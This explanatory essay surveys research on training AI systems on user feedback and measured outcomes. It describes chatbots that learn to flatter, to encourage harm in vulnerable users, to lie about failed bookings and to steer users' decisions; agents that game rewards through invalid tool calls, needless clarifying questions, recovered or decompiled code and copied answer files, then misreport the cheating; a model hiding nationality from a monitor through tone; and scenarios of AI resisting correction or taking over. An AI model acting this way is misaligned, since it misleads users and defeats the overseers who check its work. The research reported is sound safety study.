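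Two safeguards did less than the team expected. The team first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harm in the therapy environment. It did improve scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The tests also barely detected the change in models trained entirely on vulnerable users, and did not detect it at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

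The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the therapy and political environments, the filter caught most of the plainly bad examples, but the model still became more harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though the team had explicitly told it that users couldn't see the booking errors.

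### When the user acts on the advice

Most of these results are still flattery. A user in the therapy environment arrives wanting encouragement, gets it, and rates the reply immediately, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the user then gambles or steals. A model that lies about a booking is also telling the user what they want to hear, but a model that talks the user out of booking avoids a bad rating by changing the user's decision. The action advice environment tests influence on users' conduct most directly.

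In one example, a stressed simulated user asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the model replies, GPT-4o-mini estimates on a five-point scale how likely the user now is to play. The program converts this estimate into a probability, uses it to decide at random whether the user played, and tells the user the result before the conversation continues. If they played, they had a good time, which can raise their rating of the next reply. Training rewards the whole conversation, so the first reply gets some of the credit for a rating the user gave after acting.

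Invented numbers show how this can reward influence even when users like cautious and encouraging advice equally on reading it.

| | Cautious first reply | Encouraging first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the first reply | 6 | 6 |
| Users who then play | 20% | 80% |
| Average for the conversation if playing goes well | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Average for the conversation if playing goes badly | 5.3 | 4.7 |

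Users who don't play bingo give the second reply a 5. Users who play give it an 8 if they enjoyed themselves and a 3 if they didn't. A reward based on the first rating alone would treat the two replies as equal. Adding the second rating makes the reward depend on whether users play, and whether training favours encouragement or caution then depends on whether the players enjoy the game.

In the experiment, the bingo always goes well, which Williams and colleagues describe as unrealistic. They argue that, given the 2% result, only some users need to have a good time at first, since the model could learn to encourage only them. That seems reasonable for gambling or smoking, where the first try is often pleasant and the harm comes later. It is less convincing for two of the other activities in the environment, neglecting medication and buying things on impulse, which users can regret within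 days.

Within those limits, the training had the effect the theory predicts. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky activities, and a much larger share of simulated users went ahead with them. Some of the change may have come from users liking encouragement as they read it, because the average includes the first rating as well as the second. A comparison run rewarded only on the first rating would show how much. The users' behavior was also simulated, so the model learned to raise GPT-4o-mini's estimate of how a person would respond, which might be too high or too low.

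The model trained on action advice also lied consistently about failed bookings, although it had never trained on booking. So it had learned something broader than a few encouraging phrases about bingo.

It is much less clear whether the model had learned a goal. The researchers had a model trained in the therapy environment write out its reasoning before replying, with instructions that pressed it to keep examining its motives. In its reasoning, the model almost always described harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, involving a man three days off methamphetamine, it also mentioned validating his beliefs so that he would keep coming back, and then told him to take the drug. This looks like evidence of intent, but written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

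The theory also predicts that a model gains more reward from influencing users when rewards cover a longer stretch of time. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps, the team saw no significant increase in harm over horizons of one or two, which it attributes to unstable training. If that explanation is right, the result doesn't count against the prediction, but these experiments still provide no evidence for it.

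### What real thumbs-ups reward

The evidence gets less realistic as the behaviour gets more serious.

| Behaviour learned from user reactions | Kind | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Goodbyes, cheerful tone, fewer questions | Surface habit | Live product, with only the weight on hearts varied |
| Excessive praise and agreement | Flattery | Live product, with several changes at once; also in simulation |
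| Encouraging harm only in users who reward it | Flattery | Simulation only |
| Lying about a failed task | Flattery | Simulation only |
| Talking users out of a booking or into a risk | Influence on conduct | Simulation only |

"Simulation only" refers to the link with training. Real chatbots certainly affect what people do. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people toward serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. But companion apps also attract lonely and distressed people, and a handful of cases isn't enough to separate the effect of the training from the effect of who uses the apps.

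Real ratings can at least show whether the incentive exists. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over a personal decision, for example by scripting a breakup message word for word. All three types had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. In Claude's ordinary traffic, even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

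These ratings don't show that users liked the distortion itself. Someone who asks for a script and gets a good one has an obvious reason to be pleased, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The study also didn't train a chatbot on these ratings. When the team used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite distortion, the rate of distortion changed little. Rewards based on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore remove some of the incentive to distort.

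Users rate a chatbot's help differently once they have acted on it. The researchers found about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and came back regretting it. Conversations that showed this kind of harm had far fewer thumbs-ups than average. In the action-advice simulation, by contrast, users who took the risk came back happy. If regret is the more common response in real life, training on ratings given after the event would teach a chatbot to be more careful with such messages. However, the difference in thumbs-ups is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified harm by the user's regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

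False beliefs followed the opposite pattern. Some users came to believe in conspiracies that Claude had endorsed, and some of them acted on those beliefs by ending relationships or confronting the supposed plotters. Most went on believing. Conversations in which users had adopted such beliefs had more thumbs-ups than average, so even ratings collected after people had acted wouldn't have revealed the problem. These users resemble the ones in the bingo simulation, who were glad they had taken the advice. Training a chatbot on their later ratings would reward it for misleading the next person in the same way.

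## What happens when the reward moves from reactions to results

Basing the reward on what happens after a user reads an answer could make training better or worse. A buyer who rates an answer too early can correct the rating after learning whether the television has 8K resolution. But a reward that depends on more of the world also gives a model more to manipulate. Several teams have trained or selected models using signals such as whether users kept the code, whether tests passed, clicks, votes, and whether people changed their minds. Models gamed nearly all of these signals, though the gaming seldom looked like flattery.

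### Code that programmers keep

Cursor has trained two of its coding models on what programmers do with their suggestions. Tab, the simpler one, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns an average of

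0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. The model trained along these lines made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer useless ones to dismiss. Cursor wanted this result, and the reward of zero for showing nothing helped produce it.

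A similar zero caused trouble in Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. The company releases a version, turns billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from users' sessions into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs automated checks for regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

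In an A/B test, this training increased the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. The gains are small, and the post gives no margins of error. Still, a kept edit is better evidence of useful work than a thumbs-up, because code that doesn't run rarely stays in a project.

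Composer also learned to avoid being penalized for failure. It uses tools for tasks such as reading files, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. An honest attempt then scores below 0 on average whenever the chance of success is less than 50%, so an invalid call is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

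Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised it for asking too many, and the rate of editing fell sharply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

The goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions pleased users, but neither of these habits would. Both exploit the difference between scoring badly and not being scored, which exists only because a developer has to decide what to do when there is no result to measure.

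Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. Every stage from data collection to the reward formula gives the model something to exploit, but a hack that would pass a benchmark is less likely to satisfy users, who have work to finish. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

That argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition they state themselves. Their examples support a narrower claim, because staff caught the excess questions by monitoring the editing rate, and the post includes no report of users spotting either hack. Programmers can see when an agent hasn't written any code, but they may not see that an edit has opened a security hole or will make the program harder to change next year. Such an edit stays in the codebase and counts as a success. Users in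 OpenAI's A/B test liked GPT-4o's flattery, so their reactions produced no useful bug report.

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent, but the team thinks it would be clearer because the user would be judging a complete outcome instead of one edit. That would bring the reward closer to a measured result. It would also mean that a single judgment covers hours of work the user hasn't watched.

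### Code that passes tests

Some of Composer's training involves no user. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The reward comes from the program's own tests. Passing them is about as objective a result as software offers, and the model can't do it by pleasing a user.

As the model improved, it found ways to pass without doing the intended work. In one case, it recovered details of a deleted function from a cache that another tool had left behind. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out itself. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools. No user was waiting for the feature, so nobody would have complained, and the shortcut would have looked like a success in the training data. So although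 the signal was more objective, it had less of the protection that live users provide.

Long tasks also make the final result less informative. A single attempt at one of Composer's tasks can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the reward at the end. For mistakes like this, Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools, where the model went wrong and trains the model toward what it would have written with the hint. This adds judgments of individual steps to a reward based on outcomes, a partial return to process-based training.

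*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether rewarding checkable results causes cheating. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to extract certain records from a large log file, which takes about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned and copied them in two steps.

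DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share the same architecture and early training, but V3 then learned largely by imitating good answers, while R1-Zero went directly to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The difference is consistent with outcome rewards teaching cheating, but R1-Zero also skipped the training that usually turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant, and that may matter as much as the rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has also been through reinforcement learning, and it never took a shortcut on the standard tasks.

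Thaman also tried simple precautions, such as removing the answer file. These precautions cut the rate of cheating by 88% without reducing the number of tasks solved. But on harder versions of the tasks, models that had hardly cheated before cheated more often. Models may behave well on easy tasks partly because they have little to gain by cheating.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of AI agents' behaviour, which includes 25 scenarios that give agents a chance to cheat. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying the habit is "often learned in training", when a developer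 rewards a model for passing a check.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the next most honest model on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five OpenAI and Anthropic models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on hacking exercises set by the UK AI Security Institute.

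None of these figures isolates the effect of outcome rewards, because the models also differ in their data, safeguards and other training. But most leading developers now train on checkable results, and the spread in the figures suggests that such training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models about their own runs, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a user who relied on their answers would be misled either way.

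### Sales and votes in a simulation

Tests can't measure whether a sales pitch works. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts and chose a version.

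The simpler method trained the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each person thought of the two versions. The models had instructions to stay truthful. The table shows the results for text feedback on 1,024 new items per task. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
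|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won against the original model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| | Contains disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | Uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| | Contains disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
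| | Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten faults became more common. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell even as the posts won more contests.

The paper's summary gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation means that about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained some, up from 17. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to roughly 27 pitches instead of 23. The summary also pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method, and for elections it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Within any single run, greater success did come with less honesty, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than the summary suggests.

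GPT-4o labeled messages as faulty by comparing them with the source material. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 88 of 100 examples. Some faults were slight. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the listing didn't give the material, and one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of the reported 78.

When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, by an average of 18% and 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The result about election disinformation may therefore depend on who the simulated voters are.

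The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. But the "sale" in this experiment is only a reader's choice between two descriptions. The customer never receives the watch case, finds out what it is made of, or sends it back. The reward comes as soon as a thumbs-up would and depends on the same first impression, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasive writing than about rewarding results. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they have outside knowledge.

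A real shop could make the same mistake by rewarding a sales model for purchases and ignoring returns. Training would then reinforce the false claim about silicone, even though the company's own records would show the refunds.

### Clicks and changed minds

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text and was trained on the behaviour of people who weren't rating anything. Many advertisers had already tested several wordings of an ad with the same picture and audience. The team collected about 7 million pairs of such ads, labelled the one in each pair with the higher click rate as better, and trained a reward model on these labels. Each ad had at least 2,000 views, so its click rate reflected the behaviour of far more people than a paid rater's verdict does.

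In a ten-week test on almost 35,000 advertisers, those with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for those with a model that only imitated good ads. This is a relative gain of 6.7%, though the reported error implies a true gain of anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests they liked the suggestions.

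Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy. Advertisers want purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, so the team used clicks, which come earlier and are more common. It measured clicks and advertisers' use of the tool, but not whether the new wording described products accurately. An exaggeration that earned clicks would have counted as an improvement, although an advertiser still had to choose the text before users saw it.

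The team saw reward gaming during training. The reward kept rising, but the ads eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. The reward model picked the more-clicked ad in only 57% of new pairs, so there were plenty of errors to exploit. To decide when to stop training, the team used a second reward model fitted to different data and had people compare a small number of ads.

A sceptic would expect a fixed reward model to fail this way. The clicks came from real people, but no users were present during training to ignore nonsensical outputs.

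Experiments on political persuasion measure influence more directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants stated how much they agreed with a political position. Most then discussed it with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and answered again. One month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

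The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method doesn't change the policy, but it favours the same kind of reply that training on the reward model would. With two Llama models, it increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, it increased the average change in opinion by only about 0.6 points.

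The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, true or false, and the reward model favoured replies with more of them. Lying itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive, and once they accounted for the total number of claims, false ones brought no extra benefit. But a model that has to make more claims probably makes more false ones, and a reward based only on people's opinions does nothing to stop that.

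Accuracy also fell as persuasion rose in a model that OpenAI hadn't trained for this experiment, where the reward was for changing minds. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't made public what it changed between the two versions, so the cause is unknown.

The reward in these experiments depends on how participants' opinions on the issue change. Participants reported only those opinions, not whether they liked the chatbot. Agreeing with people earns a policy no reward, because it leaves their opinions unchanged. This reward would therefore do little to encourage the sycophancy that comes from rewarding approval, but it still wouldn't encourage accuracy.

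### Who can see the gaming

| Signal | Delay before the signal | Who could detect gaming | Failure seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' responses to edits | Usually under an hour | Users, and staff watching editing rates | Broken tool calls; questions in place of risky edits |
| Automatic tests | End of the task | AI monitors that inspect the work | Recovering deleted code from leftover files |
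| Choices of simulated customers and voters | On reading | A separate model with the source material | More misrepresentation and, in most runs, disinformation |
| Clicks on ads | Seconds, averaged over thousands of views | Staff reading samples; advertisers choosing text | Irrelevant or repetitive ads late in training |
| Changes of political opinion | End of the conversation | Fact-checkers | Fewer accurate claims |

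The failures follow more closely from what the source of the signal can't detect than from delay. Opinions changed within minutes and test results could take much longer, but only the changes of opinion came with false claims to the user. A voter can't tell that a statistic is wrong, a test can't detect where a piece of code came from, and a programmer who keeps an edit may not notice a flaw hidden in it.

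These systems also differ in their models, tasks and safeguards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward's reach. That requires an experiment in which two agents do the same task and receive the same scores.

### The same scores with a shorter horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, ran such experiments at Google DeepMind. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps training from rewarding a step for its later consequences. A supervisor scores each step by how good it looks and how useful it should be for the rest of the task. The two kinds of training give a step different credit:

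ordinary training: credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ

MONA: credit for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

Here *r* is the reward for a step, *t* is the last step, and *a* is the supervisor's estimate of how much the step will help later. An agent trained with MONA can still plan ahead, but only in ways the supervisor judged worthwhile in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

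| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the code that follows | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, trivial and non-trivial tests earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model toward the trivial ones. In the experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a set of good tests the team had held back.

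A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality always did. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and with suspicion for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

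The monitor's penalty made little difference. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone, probably because it tended to avoid discussing nationality from the start. The model may have learned to exploit a correlation in the style it already tended to use, more than to evade a monitor.

A third experiment shows the effect of the horizon most directly. An agent on a small grid earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a block going in. With a short horizon and good guidance, the agent pushed in one block as intended. With a longer horizon, it put a block in front of the camera and then scored twice. Williams and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in their simulated chatbots and did not find one, so this result is useful support for the theory,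 although it comes from a toy world.

All three settings are artificial, and the team designed each to allow a multi-step trick. In the programming task, the team told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The experiments show that rewarding later results can lead a model to game the reward in ways that step-by-step approval avoids, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products.

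They also bear on the proposal to collect feedback after the consequences are known. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model completed each application, and the supervisor's approval depended on how the decision turned out. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy, and the gaming returned. Liang and colleagues used simulated results to stop a chatbot from lying about televisions. Feedback based on results discourages a lie told in a single answer, but it rewarded the two-step trick in the loan task. The two remedies conflict, so a developer has to know which kind of gaming is the greater danger.

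MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. Their programming agent could also have passed its tests in one step by hard-coding the expected answers.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the supervisor doesn't understand. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. MONA would probably never teach such a move, since no supervisor would have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for systems whose plans people can no longer judge. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

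Byrnes expects such systems to be much less capable. Byrnes's post on the same basic idea, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, compares the AI to an employee who is certain, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent. The employee cares only about how the boss would judge the email, not about whether anyone answers it. Even a lazy human employee pays some attention to replies, but an AI trained this way would have no reason to, and Byrnes doubts that it could manage a complicated project.

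Byrnes also expects supervisors to face the problem users face now. An AI rewarded for steps that look good will explain them in ways that make them look good, and its explanations may become manipulative or false where the supervisor can't check them. Byrnes considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape, and accepts that the method removes much of the incentive to seek power through real-world actions. But the method removes that incentive by making the supervisor's approval the source of the AI's foresight, so its safety depends on the supervisor being harder to mislead than a user with a thumbs-up button.

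## Whether the failure would spread across an economy

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and Cursor's staff changed a reward once they noticed that Composer was avoiding edits. Each fault was in one product, and people outside the training loop could see it and had the authority to fix it. The most serious warnings about rewarding results concern a world in which AI pursues measurable goals in most companies and public bodies at once, and no one is left outside the loop who can see the faults and has the authority to fix them. A chatbot's faults are evidence about that world only if failures like them could grow to that scale.

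### Getting what we can measure

The best-known account of how that might happen comes from Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF. Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe without a malicious machine or a sudden takeover. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Trial and error suits goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants has no quick result to learn from.
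2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.
3. People therefore give AI proxies, such as profit for value to customers, or reported crime for actual crime.
4. For a while, people notice when a proxy fails. They improve it and ban the worst abuses.
5. As the whole system becomes more complex, people can no longer do this correcting by reasoning alone. They hand it to AI trained by trial and error, which needs a measurable goal of its own.
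6. Attempts at large-scale reform then meet resistance from millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

Suppose a city rewards an AI system for reducing reported crime, and the system makes crimes harder to report. The city notices and adds a survey of how safe residents feel, so the system floods them with reassuring news. The city then buys a second AI to audit the first. If its developer trained the auditor on how convincing officials found its reports, the auditor has the same incentive as a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups. Evidence about user approval is most relevant to the audit, where people judge work they can't check.

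The city could also use a final check that costs thousands of times more than a training signal, which has to be cheap because training uses it a huge number of times. For example, the city could send interviewers door to door once a year to ask who had been a victim of crime. The AI never trained on those interviews, so it has no particular reason to have learned to manipulate the results. Keeping only the systems that pass would still be a form of selection, but a much weaker one than training. An expensive check should therefore stay informative for longer than a cheap one, provided its results don't become training data.

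Competition could spread the problem even if many organisations behave well. In a later exchange about the post, Christiano said that those pursuing easily measured goals would be more successful and so come to control more of the world's resources. In an invented example, two groups of firms start with equal wealth. One pursues whatever it can measure and grows by 8% a year, while the other holds back and grows by 5%. After 50 years the more careful group is more than 11 times as rich as it was, and its members might feel that things had gone very well, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to a fifth.

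In the comments under the post, Christiano clarified that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, and that the story describes a likely form of failure if they don't. He also assumed that people would try to make AI safe. They might train it to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, but the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts that humans can't comprehend.

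He added that the period described in Part I could be brief, because AI progress might be so fast by then that a takeover by force would follow perhaps a year later. That would leave little time for the fourth step, noticing and patching, which is the only step we can observe in today's products.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work and cooperation, which has kept them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody planned it. If AI takes over the work, the systems no longer depend on people, and people also lose much of their power to steer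 them.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received around 60% of that output for over a century. People can buy goods largely because employers need their labour. If AI replaced that labour, firms would have less reason to make what people want, unless people received money another way.

States have depended on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue depend on their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies could also become less responsive. It might also have automated security forces that never refuse an order. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to fade along with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

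Kulveit and colleagues think the connections between systems such as the economy and the state can make things worse, even though one system might be expected to correct another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits lobbying for rules that let it replace more. If the state instead shares out the profits of AI, incomes are safe for the moment, but citizens then rely on a state that doesn't need them.

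The two accounts need different evidence. Christiano's account requires AI that pursues bad proxies, whereas what Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. A flattering chatbot is evidence about the first problem but almost no evidence about whether a government would neglect citizens whose taxes it no longer needed. The accounts overlap where incentives already reward harm. A company that gains from compulsive use, for instance, could encourage it more effectively with AI.

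Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their study of Claude conversations. A person who sends a breakup message that Claude wrote may have acted against their own values, but they still have a job, a vote and the option of ignoring Claude next time. Gradual disempowerment would take those away. Sharma and colleagues also expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone, so influence may at first shift from some people to others.

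*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply from August 2025, argues that the failure might spread no further. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to whoever owns capital, and by default the owners are people. The reply accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but questions why the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would also lose theirs. A truthful AI would warn them, and they would be few enough to make a deal. The reply guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

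Critics also doubt that society would remain so passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the opposition that might slow or reverse it. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they think is coming. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and organise. They argue that the pressures in each system would weaken resistance in the others. The outcome would depend on how strong the opposing forces are, which neither side measures.

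### Doubts about measurement

*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (2019) raises three doubts about Christiano's story. It begins by arguing that people usually try a new tool on everything and stop when it gives silly answers. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented a method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

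Dantzig could read the menu before eating anything, but an AI system that places orders or sets prices may act before anyone reviews the plan. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot than a menu with an absurd amount of vinegar. Dantzig's diet is a weak precedent for Christiano's scenario, which concerns a time when AI runs most of the economy. But the example does show why detecting errors matters so much, since a proxy is much more dangerous when its failures look plausible than when they are absurd.

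The post's next objection was that machine learning was already in wide use by the end of the 2010s, yet nobody could point to signs of the failure. This objection is now weaker for individual products, because Meta's chatbot and Cursor's Composer have since gamed their rewards. It is still reasonable for the economy as a whole, since the developers caught this behavior.

Finally, the post asks why ease of measurement should matter more than machine learning's other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data. Economists have at most a few hundred yearly figures for a country's output, so AI might advance much faster in the study of individual markets than in the study of whole economies, and that imbalance could cause trouble too. One answer is that better learning methods should reduce the need for data, but nobody knows how to score a good society, no matter how much data they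 have. AlphaProof's success in mathematics, where a program can check each proof, fits this answer, but it doesn't show that AI must stay poor at tasks whose results can't be checked. A general system may carry skills it learned on checkable tasks over to the rest.

### Why a bad proxy would last

Even if proxies failed everywhere, people might replace them. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) lists five things that could prevent this. Competitors may be unable to give up a harmful system on their own. People who profit from it may influence the regulators. It may be unclear whether the system is harmful, because most measured indicators are rising. Society may come to depend on the system. And the AI may act to prevent changes to it.

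A critic replied that only the last of these explains why *misaligned* AI would persist. The others explain why society would keep using AI, but a society that can't do without AI can still improve it. For example, banning social media would be hard, but changing how a platform ranks posts would be much easier. On this view, a failed proxy threatens humanity permanently only if the AI also seeks power and resists correction. Another participant largely agreed, and saw the less severe form of the problem as a missed chance to govern ourselves better.

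Clarke's historical examples support the critic as much as Clarke. When the British colonised New Zealand, each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made many Māori better off at first. Later the British took control through manipulation, confiscation and war. This supports Clarke by showing how competition and early benefits can draw people into a trap, but it also supports the critic because the British sought power.

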